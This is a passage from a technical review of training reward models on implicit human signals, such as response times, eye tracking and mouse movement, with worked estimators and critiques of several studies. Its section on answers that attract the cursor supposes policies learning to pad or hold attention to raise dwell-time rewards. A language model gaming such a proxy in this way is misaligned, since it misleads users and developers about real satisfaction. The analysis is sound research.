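Response time helps most when preferences are strong. A rater with a drift of 4 picks B about once in 56 choices, and a rater with a drift of 8 about once in 3,000, so it would take many choices to tell them apart by choices alone. But the second rater's mean response time is about half the first's. Response time adds little when preferences are weak, because a rater with a drift of 0.5 takes 14.7 seconds on average and one with no preference takes 15.

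### The ratio fails when raters disagree

In the divided population from the previous section, 60% prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 4. A wins most comparisons, although its average utility is 0.4 points lower than B's. If we don't know who made which choice, dividing the mean choice by the mean response time still favors A.

With b = 0.5, the mean choice is 0.6 × 0.762 − 0.4 × 0.964 = 0.071, and the mean time is 0.6 × 0.190 + 0.4 × 0.120 = 0.162 minutes. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives 0.44, and multiplying that by b gives +0.22, which still favours A.

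Each rater's average choice equals v/b times that rater's mean response time, so dividing the pooled choices by the pooled time gives an average of the drifts in which slow raters count more. Raters who prefer A take 11.4 seconds and those who prefer B take 7.2, so the ratio gives extra weight to the raters who prefer A, whose preferences are weaker.

### Weighting each choice by its time

Echenique and colleagues solve this by converting the time of each choice into a weight before averaging. If z is the choice (+1 or −1) and t the time, their estimate of average utility is the mean of z × w(t) over all labels, where

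$$w(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\left(c_k^2/t-1\right)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k=(2k+1)\,b$$

This is very nearly b/t − 1/b for quick choices. With b = 0.5, a choice made in 3 seconds has a weight of 8, one made in 6 seconds a weight of 3, and one made in 12 seconds a weight of 0.65. After 30 seconds the weight is below 0.01.

For a rater with any drift v, the average of z × w(t) is exactly v. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other smooth function of time can replace w(t) here. The proof uses the fact that, in the drift-diffusion model, one rater's choices and response times on a given pair are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages.

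In our example, the raters who prefer A have an average weight of 2.63 and an average choice of 0.762, which multiply to 2. For those who prefer B, the averages are 4.15 and −0.964, which multiply to −4. The average over everyone is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which is the right answer.

We don't need to know which rater gave each label, because each label is an unbiased estimate of its rater's drift, and averaging these estimates across raters gives an unbiased estimate of the average drift. Choices alone can't provide such an estimate, because the average over many choices must lie between whatever two numbers we assign to "A" and "B", whereas the drift v can be arbitrarily large.

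A single weighted choice is a very poor estimate. If a rater with a drift of 2 chooses A after 3 seconds, the choice contributes 8, but if the same choice takes 30 seconds, it contributes almost zero. The method needs many labels before these errors cancel.

To handle many different pairs, Echenique and colleagues assume that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. They run an ordinary linear regression of z × w(t) on the difference in features between the two answers, which recovers the average feature weights in the population. They leave using this method to train a full reward model or policy for future work.

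One stated reason for using response time to measure preference strength is to get around Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The theorem assumes that we can't compare how strongly different people feel, and response time is supposed to make that comparison possible.

### Estimating the boundary

The weights depend on the boundary distance b, which nobody knows in advance. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses. The more distant the boundary, the rarer very fast responses are, almost regardless of drift, because evidence can reach a distant boundary very quickly only through an extreme run of noise.

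They calculate L(λ), the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all labels. When λ is large, this is nearly zero for all but the fastest responses. As λ grows, −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b, but slowly. Comparing two values of λ removes most of the error:

$$\hat b = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

For the 60/40 population and λ = 50, roughly the value the researchers would use for a million labels, the simple version gives a boundary of 0.37 and the two-value version 0.49. The true boundary is 0.5.

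### Tests on simulated choices and on money

Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on choices and response times simulated with the drift-diffusion model. In one test, raters' drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.25. An estimate from choices alone settles at about 0.22 instead of 0.25, even with unlimited labels and the true boundary known. The error of the response-time estimate kept shrinking as the sample grew from a thousand labels to a million, and having to estimate the boundary increased that error only moderately. Results were similar with four features and up to ten million labels.

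Since the simulated raters obeyed the model exactly, these tests confirm the mathematics but can't tell us whether people behave this way.

The test with real people used data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. The data contain 13,793 choices by 98 people, each between a smaller sum today ($0.50 to $9.50) and $10 after a delay of one day to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person and used the average of the results as the target. They then drew random samples of choices, hid who had made them, and tried to recover the relative importance of money and delay.

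They measured success by cosine similarity, where 1 means the estimated weights have exactly the right proportions. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Adding response times raised the similarity to 0.998 in samples of 5,000, reducing the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

This is encouraging, but choices alone were already very close to the target. The target is also flawed because a Bradley–Terry fit for one person gives the product of drift and boundary. Cautious people have wider boundaries, so averaging these fits gives them more weight. People can also read two amounts and a delay at a glance, unlike two chatbot answers.

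### Methods that assume a shared score

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) earlier combined choices and response times in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. In their setting, an algorithm decides which pair of options to ask about next, and each option's score is a weighted sum of its features. According to Sawarni and colleagues, using response times made learning substantially more efficient than using choices alone, but the estimator's guarantee requires many answers to the same question.

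Sawarni and colleagues wanted a method for ordinary datasets, where each pair is different and the reward model is a neural network. They set the boundary to 1, so that the score gap r is simply the mean choice divided by the mean time. One could train a network to predict the mean time t for each pair and then fit r by minimising (z − r × t)², but any error in t would go straight into r. Their loss adds a correction:

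$$\big(z - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

Here T is the time the rater actually took and r̃ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for instance from an ordinary reward model. Suppose the predicted time is 10% too high and the rough estimate is 10% too low. The simple loss then gives a gap 9% too low, but the correction reduces this error to about 1%, because the remaining error is proportional to the product of the two initial errors.

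They also prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, the error variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the true score gaps, while that of their estimate grows only polynomially. This fits the table above, where choices hardly change beyond a drift of 4 but times still do. On synthetic and semi-synthetic benchmarks, including one with preferences between images, their loss consistently beat both the choice-only loss and the version without the correction.

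However, they assume that all raters share one score. If the loss were applied to anonymous labels from the 60/40 population, minimising it would give the pooled ratio and favour A, even with a perfect estimate of the mean time.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response time to adapt a model to a new rater. The model predicts the rater's next choice from some of their labelled comparisons, without retraining. They prove that a model given only choices fails for some raters, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times makes correct predictions possible. They report substantial improvements on synthetic data and on datasets of real people's decisions.

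The impossibility result applies to a very simple transformer, which averages the rater's choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. In the same set-up, an ordinary logistic regression on one rater's choices would recover that rater's weights, given enough comparisons, so the choices do contain the information that this transformer loses. When the labels come anonymously from many raters, by contrast, no method that uses only choices can recover the average.

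### Ranking comparisons by speed

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these assumptions. They assume only that faster choices tend to indicate stronger preferences among comparisons made under similar conditions, such as those by the same rater. They don't use the formula for the mean time.

The method sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. Suppose a rater judged one pair in 5 seconds and another in 12. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the reward model's gaps between the chosen and the rejected answer in the two pairs. The loss is

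$$-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} - \log\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The loss is 0.72 if the gap is 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, and 1.53 if the gaps are swapped. The 1 in each denominator acts as an extra item with a gap of zero that is always ranked last, which pushes both gaps to be positive. With only one comparison, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix labels with and without response times.

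Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this with simulated raters and only 50 training comparisons. They divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a random factor, as if some raters were much slower than others. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new pairs, averaged over 100 runs. In the rows marked "random times", the time depends on preference strength but follows a simpler formula than in the drift-diffusion model.

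| Simulated raters | Choices only | Ranked within groups | Ranked all together | Times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, speeds differ | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| Random times, speeds differ | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| Drift-diffusion, same speed | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Random times, same speed | 76.0 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 68.3 |

Response times helped when the method compared them within a group. When it ranked fast and slow raters together, accuracy fell well below that of choices alone. Accuracy was lower still with shuffled times, so using an uninformative signal can make a reward model much less accurate. The gains were smallest when the simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model, which produced the noisiest times.

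### A test with language-model answers

Echenique and colleagues write that standard datasets for training language models don't record response times. MultiPref is an exception. It contains 10,461 pairs of language-model answers, judged by a pool of 227 raters, and records how long each rater spent on each pair they judged.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, using one randomly chosen label from the four for each pair. To make the times comparable, they ranked comparisons only against others from the same rater with text of similar length, and they limited each ranking to two comparisons to reduce the effect of noise. They compared this method with two variants, one that ranked comparisons at random and one that ranked them by whether raters called their preference slight or clear. The table shows accuracy on MultiPref's test pairs and the score on RewardBench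 2, the successor to RewardBench, averaged over 30 runs.

| Signal of strength | MultiPref | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (three passes through the data) | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| None (two passes) | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Random rankings | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |

Response times did no better than random rankings on either test, and on RewardBench 2 they lowered the score by about 5 points compared with ordinary training. The improvement over three passes on MultiPref isn't evidence that response times help, because random rankings produced it too, and stopping after two passes produced a larger one.

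The method itself can work with real labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, the RewardBench 2 score rose to 55.6%, and the reward model matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But this ranking requires four people to judge every pair, and the ordinary reward model was trained on only one of their labels per pair.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because of how MultiPref was collected, and they recommend trying again with a simpler task or better filtering. Raters also had to state the strength of their preference, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and give reasons, and the recorded time includes all of this. Their view seems fair, and a clean measurement of decision time might still help. But a developer can't simply take the times from an existing annotation tool and expect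 an improvement.

### Raters who differ in speed or caution

Echenique and colleagues' weights require all raters to have the same boundary. They prove that if the boundaries differ, their estimate of the boundary b approaches the lowest one in the population. They conclude that this variation "is not harmless", although the estimate stays roughly right if all boundaries are close together.

The error can be large. Suppose the 40% who prefer B by 4 points are twice as cautious as the others, with a boundary of 1 instead of 0.5. Their average response time rises from 7.2 to 15 seconds. The method estimates b as 0.5, attributes their slowness to weak preferences, and gives an average of about +0.9 instead of −0.4. Choices alone would give about +0.1, so in this case the correction makes the result worse.

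Echenique and colleagues propose estimating a separate boundary for each group of raters or type of task. This helps if caution differs between groups that the developer can identify, such as two annotation companies. It can't correct for differences between individuals in the same group if each contributes one anonymous label. A developer with many labels from each known rater could estimate each rater's boundary separately, but the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need such data.

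Drift may also depend on skill. A chemist and a layperson may care equally about whether a chemistry answer is right, but the chemist will probably see a mistake sooner. In the drift-diffusion model the chemist has a larger drift, so an average of drifts gives the chemist's preference more weight. That may be desirable for factual questions, but it is harder to defend for matters of taste, where it would favour people who make up their minds quickly.

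Ranking within each rater, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, avoids both problems because a slow rater is compared only with themselves. But it also prevents comparisons between raters. A rater who cares deeply about every pair and one who hardly cares about any would produce the same rankings, so this method can't recover the −0.4 either.

### Distraction and careless clicks

A rater who stops to answer the phone will appear to have found the choice difficult. How much this matters depends on the estimator. If a rater has a drift of 2 and takes a ten-minute break during one comparison in a hundred, the mean time rises from 0.19 to 0.29 minutes, and the estimate from the simple ratio falls from 2 to 1.3. The weights of Echenique and colleagues are less affected by breaks because they give very slow choices almost no weight. If a tenth of all labels involve a break, the estimate for the 60/40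 population shrinks from −0.4 to −0.36 but keeps its sign. Rankings are also fairly robust, since a ten-minute break can only move a comparison to the bottom of the list.

Very fast clicks are a bigger problem for the weighted estimate. With b = 0.5, a choice made in one second has a weight of 28, over 40 times that of a choice made in 12 seconds. If A always appeared first and 2% of labels were one-second clicks on the first answer, the estimate would move from −0.4 to +0.17. Showing the answers in random order would make the effects of such clicks cancel on average, but the clicks would still add a lot of noise.

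They would also distort the boundary, which the method estimates from the fastest responses. If 1% of labels were one-second clicks, the estimate from the earlier example would fall from 0.49 to 0.40. Developers could discard implausibly fast labels, but the cutoff they chose could also remove the fastest genuine choices, which the method relies on most.

Quick mistakes are harder to filter out. The rater who skims the answer about red wine and misses the mention of hot water may choose it within seconds. An ordinary reward model counts this choice as one wrong label, but a method based on response time also treats it as a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model allows for errors, but assumes that a rater's wrong choices on a pair take as long as the right ones.

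Even when raters are attentive, their response times measure the strength of their whole preference, including any bias they share. If raters quickly choose long answers because those answers look thorough, training on response times will make the reward model reward length more strongly.

### Reading time

A rater has to read two answers before choosing between them, and for chatbot answers this may take much longer than the decision. Counting reading time as decision time makes every preference look weaker than it is. Adding 15 seconds of reading to each choice in the first table would reduce the estimated drifts of 0.5, 2 and 4 to 0.25, 0.86 and 1.3. Strong preferences shrink the most, so the ratio loses information about preference strength that response time was supposed to add.

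The boundary estimate is even more sensitive to reading time. With λ = 50, half a minute of reading would raise it from 0.49 to about 8, because no fast responses would be left. Echenique and colleagues correct for this by comparing three values of λ instead of two. Their method estimates the reading time along with the boundary, subtracts it from every response time, and drops responses that are then too short. They prove that this recovers the right average, but only if the reading time is the same for every rater and every pair.

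That assumption is reasonable for a choice between $5 today and $10 next month, but not for a choice between chatbot answers. Two answers of 150 words each take 90 seconds to read at 200 words a minute, but 60 seconds at 300 words a minute. That 30-second difference is several times the decision times in our example. Echenique and colleagues leave varying reading times for future work.

For long answers, they suggest adding a feature to the drift to represent how hard the texts are to compare. This may not work, because in their linear model an extra feature pushes the drift towards one of the two answers, which changes the predicted choice as well as the time, whereas slow reading lengthens the response time whichever answer the rater prefers.

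Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known and subtract it from response time. They note that researchers often assume reading time is constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. They state that small errors in the assumed value have only a second-order effect on their loss. However, the errors may not be small when the answers are long.

If nobody corrects response times for length, a reward model trained on them will treat preferences between long answers as weaker than preferences between short ones. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing times only within each of eight ranges of text length, but two texts of the same length can still differ in difficulty, and raters may skim one pair and study the next. Total time includes both reading and deciding, and to separate them we would need to know what the rater was looking at.

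## Gaze and mouse movement while reading answers

An eye tracker records where a rater is looking, so it can help separate reading time from deciding time. It can also show what the rater never read. If a rater picks an answer that recommends washing a wool jumper in hot water, but never looked at the word "hot", the choice is probably a slip.

Mouse tracking is a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. Some people point at text with the mouse as they read, and readers usually have to move it to scroll through a long answer.

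### From eye movements to numbers

When people read, their eyes jump from place to place and take in words mainly during fixations, the pauses between jumps. Software assigns each fixation to the nearest word, so researchers can calculate several measures for that word. Suppose a rater looks at "hot" for 0.3 seconds, reads on, then returns to it for 0.5 seconds. The first fixation duration is 0.3 seconds, the number of fixations is 2, and the total reading time is 0.8 seconds. For a whole answer, researchers can also measure dwell time (how long the rater stayed on it), how far the rater got, and whether they came back to it after reading something else.

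A developer can attach the gaze or mouse measurements for each word to the reward model's embedding of that word. They can also summarise the whole reading in a few numbers, such as the difference in dwell time between two answers, and give these to a simpler classifier.

Readers take in some of the text around the word they fixate on, so assigning each fixation to a single word is a simplification. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads attention over the area around the gaze point, and reports that a reward model trained this way predicted preferences more accurately than a baseline.

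### Gaze predicted from the text

During policy training, a reward model scores huge numbers of answers that nobody has read, so there is no gaze to record. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) therefore predicted gaze in *Seeing Eye to AI*. Their method, GazeReward, uses a separate model, trained on eye-tracking data, to predict how long people tend to look at each word. They tried two such predictors, one that outputs only total reading time and one that outputs five measures.

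A small network turns these numbers into vectors of the same size as the reward model's word embeddings. GazeReward adds these vectors to the embeddings or places them in front of the text as extra input. The reward model trains with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, while the gaze predictor stays fixed.

The table shows how often the reward models scored the preferred answer higher, without gaze features and with the best combination of features.

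| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The gains are between 4 and 9 percentage points. The paper's figure of "over 10%" is relative to the baseline. Every combination of features beat its baseline on average, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the best combination, although its size might. The test sets were small (416 and 364 pairs), so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

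The HelpSteer2 baselines were hardly better than guessing, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The paper's largest gain started from a baseline that was worse than guessing. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, which the paper reports as a 47% improvement. Each test item has two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

### Why predicted gaze cannot describe a particular rater

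The gaze predictor receives the same prompt x and answer y as the reward model. If f is the predictor, the reward with gaze features is

$$r\big(x, y, f(x,y)\big)$$

which still depends only on the prompt and the answer. If one rater studies both answers about the jumper and another skims them, the predicted gaze is identical for both. It therefore can't be used to tell which of their labels is more reliable, or that one of them loves bulleted steps.

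A plausible reason for the improved accuracy is that the predictor has learned something useful from other texts, such as which words are rare or hard to read. A reward model trained on only about 6,000 pairs may do better with a ready-made measure of difficulty than if it had to learn one. This benefit would be real, but it would come from a better description of the text, which a reward model with enough training data could learn without gaze.

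The extra layers and inputs may also help regardless of the values they contain. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared GazeReward with the same reward model without gaze features. A comparison with shuffled gaze features would be more informative. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar control for response times and found that random rankings did just as well as the real ones.

The predictors were trained on small collections of text, each with at most about 2,500 sentences and none chosen for the task of judging chatbot answers. People may read differently when they have to choose between two answers.

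### Recorded gaze compared with predicted gaze

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), partly the same group, checked this in *OASST-ETC Dataset* by recording 24 people in a laboratory. They took 360 prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations with quality rankings, and selected the two answers to each prompt that were ranked furthest apart. Participants read and rated one answer, then the other, and then chose between them. Each person judged 30 prompts from a set of 45, skipping those they felt least qualified to assess.

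People looked slightly longer at each word in the rejected answers. The average difference in total reading time was 0.20 standard deviations, and the differences in first fixation duration and number of fixations were about the same size. If the differences between answers are normally distributed, people spent longer per word on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs, so guessing the preferred answer from reading time alone would be only a little better than chance.

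The researchers then ran one of the GazeReward predictors on the same texts. It predicted a difference of 0.12 standard deviations in total reading time and no clear difference in the number of fixations. On the 107 pairs that three people had read, the recorded difference in total reading time was 0.26, while the predicted difference was 0.09 and could not be distinguished from zero. The predictor did better on first fixation duration, predicting a difference of 0.22 against a recorded 0.18. Predicted gaze therefore resembles recorded gaze in some respects but misses much of the difference in total reading time.

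However, "preferred" and "rejected" here refer to the original OASST1 rankings, not to the 24 readers' choices. An appendix reports that the readers agreed with those rankings in only 58% of trials, even though the answers had been far apart in rank. The difference in reading time therefore isn't reliable evidence of the readers' own preferences. It may come from the texts instead, since the preferred answers were longer and people may skim more of a long answer, which lowers the average time per word.

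### Re-reading and agreement between raters

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded reading without an eye tracker. In their interface, the prompt and both answers are blurred, and raters have to move the cursor over the text to reveal it. The researchers treated a pause of 0.16 to 4 seconds on a word as a fixation. They recruited 300 people, each of whom judged ten pairs, and obtained three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

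Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected answer in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. When raters re-read anything, they returned last to the chosen answer in 74% of cases. This looks like a final check before choosing, although they could also have become more interested in an answer they already preferred.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more often. Moving between answers happened in about 18% of trials. Both patterns involve returning to a text, so a developer who only counted returns would mix careful confirmation with indecision.

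Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. This fits the drift-diffusion account, in which people take longer over weak preferences. Their path through the prompt and answers was slightly longer, averaging 2.56 moves compared with 2.42. Both differences are small, and the standard deviation of path length across trials was 0.97, about seven times the difference between the two averages.

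The study compared pairs of raters who agreed with pairs who disagreed, so the texts may explain the result. Two confusing answers could cause both slow reading and disagreement, even if every rater was equally careful. Slow reading may therefore help identify difficult comparisons without identifying unreliable raters. de Langis and colleagues suggest using reading patterns in reward models but did not train such a model.

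Raters also skipped more words in the answer they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6), mostly near the end. They often seem to have decided before they finished reading. This makes it hard to separate reading time from decision time, even with a word-by-word record of their reading. One could count as decision time only the time after a rater has gone through both answers once, but some raters had probably chosen by then.

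Raters read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). This is only mildly reassuring, because raters can agree and still be wrong. If all three stop reading before a mistake in the last paragraph, for example, they may agree on a rating that ignores it. Their skipping would then bias them all towards answers with good openings.

### Recording the cursor and a webcam

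The blurred text in PreferRead makes people read unnaturally, and some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text unblurred and recorded ordinary mouse movement, along with gaze estimated from a webcam. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks.

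Workers picked a topic they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions. For 695 questions, they saw answers from two language models side by side and chose the better one. For the rest, they saw one answer and compared it with the previous one. The website recorded the cursor position and estimated gaze point about ten times a second.

Chang and colleagues turned these recordings into features such as how long the worker spent on each answer, how far they read, and how these differed between the left and right answers. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice. The table shows its accuracy on the side-by-side comparisons. The last column shows how much a policy's answers improved after it was trained on the predicted choices, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale.

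| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers (a small language model) | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Random forest with all features | 60.7% | – |
| Random forest with the 50 selected features | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The same, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| The same, without mouse movement | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The workers' choices were very hard to predict from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't trained on these choices, predicted only 53% of them. The four language models that wrote the answers were all good, and the workers didn't know the topics well, so obvious mistakes probably decided few comparisons.

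Unlike predicted gaze, these recordings contain information about the particular person, because two workers can read the same pair differently. But most of that information was available from the mouse alone. Adding gaze to the mouse features raised accuracy by 1.5 points, or about ten of the 695 comparisons, while adding the mouse features to gaze raised it by 3.3 points, or about 23 comparisons.

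The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably too large. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by training a forest on all the data, including the test comparisons, so features that matched the test labels by coincidence were more likely to be kept. The forest with all features avoids this problem, and its accuracy was 60.7%, about 5 points above the text model. The figures without gaze or without the mouse also use the selected features, so they are likely to be inflated too.

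A fairer comparison would also use the same kind of classifier throughout. When the researchers instead added the selected features to the small language model's input, its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 59.0%.

### Testing on new workers

Just 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. Chang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They say they split the 695 questions, but don't say whether they kept each worker's questions in the same part.

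If the split was random, nearly every tested worker also contributed training data, and the same conversation would usually appear in both the training and test data. When a tested question comes from a three-question conversation, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two questions is in the training data. The two language models also stayed the same throughout a conversation, so a worker who preferred the left-hand model on one question would often prefer it on the next.

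A random forest could exploit this even without the worker's identity as an input. For example, one feature is the share of time the worker's head was in the recommended position for the webcam. This could help the forest identify a person or session and then predict the choice it had learned for that session.

Some evidence goes against this. The researchers gave the forest the identities of the five most active workers and the names of the language models, and neither helped. But this test covered only five workers and didn't identify individual conversations.

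The 64% is therefore the accuracy on new questions from mostly familiar workers. That may be good enough for a company that has already collected choices from a user and wants to infer more from that user's behaviour. A company that wants to apply the model to strangers needs to test it on raters who were not in the training data. A drop as large as the one Geva and colleagues found for unfamiliar writers on OpenBookQA would eliminate the whole gain here.

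The recordings may also have captured part of the act of choosing, because some features covered the whole session, including the time workers spent entering their judgments. The preference buttons were below the answers, so if a worker's cursor tended to cross or rest on the preferred answer on its way to a button, the forest could learn this habit. The researchers also calculated many of the features without the estimated judging time, but they don't report the accuracy with those versions alone.

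### Scrolling, layout and webcam accuracy

Mouse movement was much more useful on long answers, apparently because workers had to scroll. The cursor was strongly correlated with gaze on medium and long answers, but only weakly on short ones, because workers could read those without touching the mouse. When the researchers trained a separate forest for each length, the one for short answers depended much more on gaze.

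One of the clearest patterns was that workers tended to prefer answers they had read further into. This makes sense, because people stop reading answers they dislike. The effect levelled off among workers who had read very little or nearly everything. Almost everyone reaches the end of a short answer, so how far they read adds little information in those cases.

This also means a motionless cursor is ambiguous. The short, correct answer about the jumper may fit in its box, so the rater can read it without moving the mouse. The longer answer needs scrolling, which brings the cursor into its box and keeps it there. A simple model that rewarded cursor time would favour the longer answer even if the rater preferred the short one. Chang and colleagues used a random forest partly because it can treat the same movement differently depending on the answer's length.

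The position of an answer also changes how people read it. Workers read the left answer faster than the right one. They concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, while in the left answer their attention moved to the end of the first line and the start of the next few. A reward model trained on side-by-side answers may misinterpret the same behaviour on a phone, where answers usually appear one below the other. In the part of IFLLM that showed one answer at a time, workers preferred the current answer to the previous one in 70% of cases. The researchers discarded some of these comparisons to balance the data, which left 248.

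De Langis and colleagues tracked mouse movement instead of webcam gaze because, citing earlier work, they considered the frame rate and calibration of webcams too poor for the small eye movements of reading. Even with dedicated equipment, fixations in the laboratory recordings for OASST-ETC drifted onto the lines above or below. The researchers had to correct for this drift and replace two participants whose recordings were poor.

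Chang and colleagues used large text, required a minimum calibration accuracy of 70%, and assumed that a worker who had looked at an answer was still looking at it for the next second. These methods are reasonable for estimating which answer someone is reading and roughly how far they have got, but much less suitable for finding out whether a rater noticed the words "hot water". The camera may be part of the reason gaze helped only a little in IFLLM, and a good eye tracker might do better.

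### Training a policy on the predicted choices

The IFLLM reward model can't score an answer until somebody has read it, so it can't be used in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new answers. Chang and colleagues instead used it to label pairs of answers that workers had already read, then trained eight small language models, of between 1 and 4 billion parameters, on those labels with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the answers each model gave to 300 questions before and after this training.

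The forest without gaze data gave the best result. Its labels raised the average score by 0.35 points out of ten, compared with 0.12 for the text model's labels. The judge preferred the answers written after training in 53.5% of cases and those written before it in 42.0%. Six of the eight models improved more with the mouse-based labels, while GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 3B improved more with the text-based ones.

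Greater accuracy didn't lead to a better policy. The forest with both signals predicted the workers' choices best, but its labels raised the score by only 0.19. The researchers suspect that the forest overfitted to noise in the gaze data, which made the policies worse at long answers.

Even more strangely, the workers' actual choices produced a gain of only 0.11, less than a third of the gain from the forest's predictions, which were wrong more than a third of the time. Chang and colleagues think the predictions did better because each comes with a confidence that their version of DPO can use, while the choices have none. The forest may also have smoothed out some careless choices. But GPT-4.1-mini may give high scores to different answers from the ones the workers preferred, in which case a high score isn't evidence that the policy has learned what the workers wanted.

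In a small human evaluation, two workers judged each answer that Llama 3.2 3B gave to 30 prompts, before and after training on labels from either the forest with both signals or the text model. The forest without gaze, which had been more successful, wasn't included. Overall scores rose by 0.38 points after training on the forest's labels. For the text model's labels, the paper reports a fall of 0.41 in one table and 0.05 in another. The workers found answers from the model trained on the forest's labels more relevant and more factual, but slightly less informative. These results support the claim that implicit signals helped, but not the size of the improvement that GPT-4.1-mini measured.

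### Answers that attract the cursor

Chang and colleagues say their training makes language models produce answers that users are more likely to point at with the mouse. Pointing at an answer and liking it often go together, but a policy can increase pointing without making users like the answers more.

A reward model based on dwell time would give a useful answer, a padded one and a badly written one the same score if raters spent equally long on them. Suppose a rater takes 30 seconds to read a clear 100-word answer, at 0.3 seconds per word. That time could rise to 45 seconds for at least three reasons: the answer is so useful that the rater rereads half of it, it contains 50 extra words of padding, or it is so badly written that the rater needs 0.45 seconds per word.

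The recordings give some reason to worry about treating longer reading time as a sign of a better answer. In OASST-ETC, people spent more time per word on lower-ranked answers, and in PreferRead, slow reading went with disagreement. de Langis and colleagues also show one reading in which a rater, judging answers to a question about flavourings for beef patties, lingered on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater still chose that answer, but the time they spent on the odd sentence is not a good reason to write more sentences like it.

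The IFLLM policies show no sign of padding. Their average answer length, in the paper's measure, fell from 228.6 to 202.5 after training on the mouse-based labels. However, the policies had little opportunity to learn what holds a reader's attention, because they were trained for only one round, on answers written by other language models.

The risk is greater in the cycle that Chang and colleagues propose, in which better answers attract more users, whose mouse movements then provide more training data. If each new policy wrote answers that took slightly longer to work through, the recordings would look like growing satisfaction. Developers could detect this by asking some users in every round to compare answers explicitly, and checking whether the answers they preferred still had longer dwell times.

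## Facial expressions, voice and brain signals

Gaze can show that a rater read the words "hot water", but not what the rater thought of them. A frown, a groan or a change in brain activity at that moment might reveal more. Researchers have used such reactions to train robots and game-playing programs for more than a decade, but few have tried them with language models. The programs that decode these reactions work moderately well on the people who supplied their training data. On new people they usually need recalibrating, and some do no better than chance.

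### From a reaction to a training signal

A developer first records the person, for example with a webcam or scalp electrodes. The developer then trains a decoder on recordings whose correct interpretation is already known. The decoder turns each new recording into an evaluation, such as the probability that the person is dissatisfied. Finally, the developer has to work out which part of the answer caused the reaction.

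The known interpretations limit what the decoder can learn. If they are the rater's own button presses, the decoder learns to reproduce those presses, including the mistaken ones. In a game, the score shows which moves were bad, so a decoder can learn how people react to a real error, but chatbot answers have no such score.

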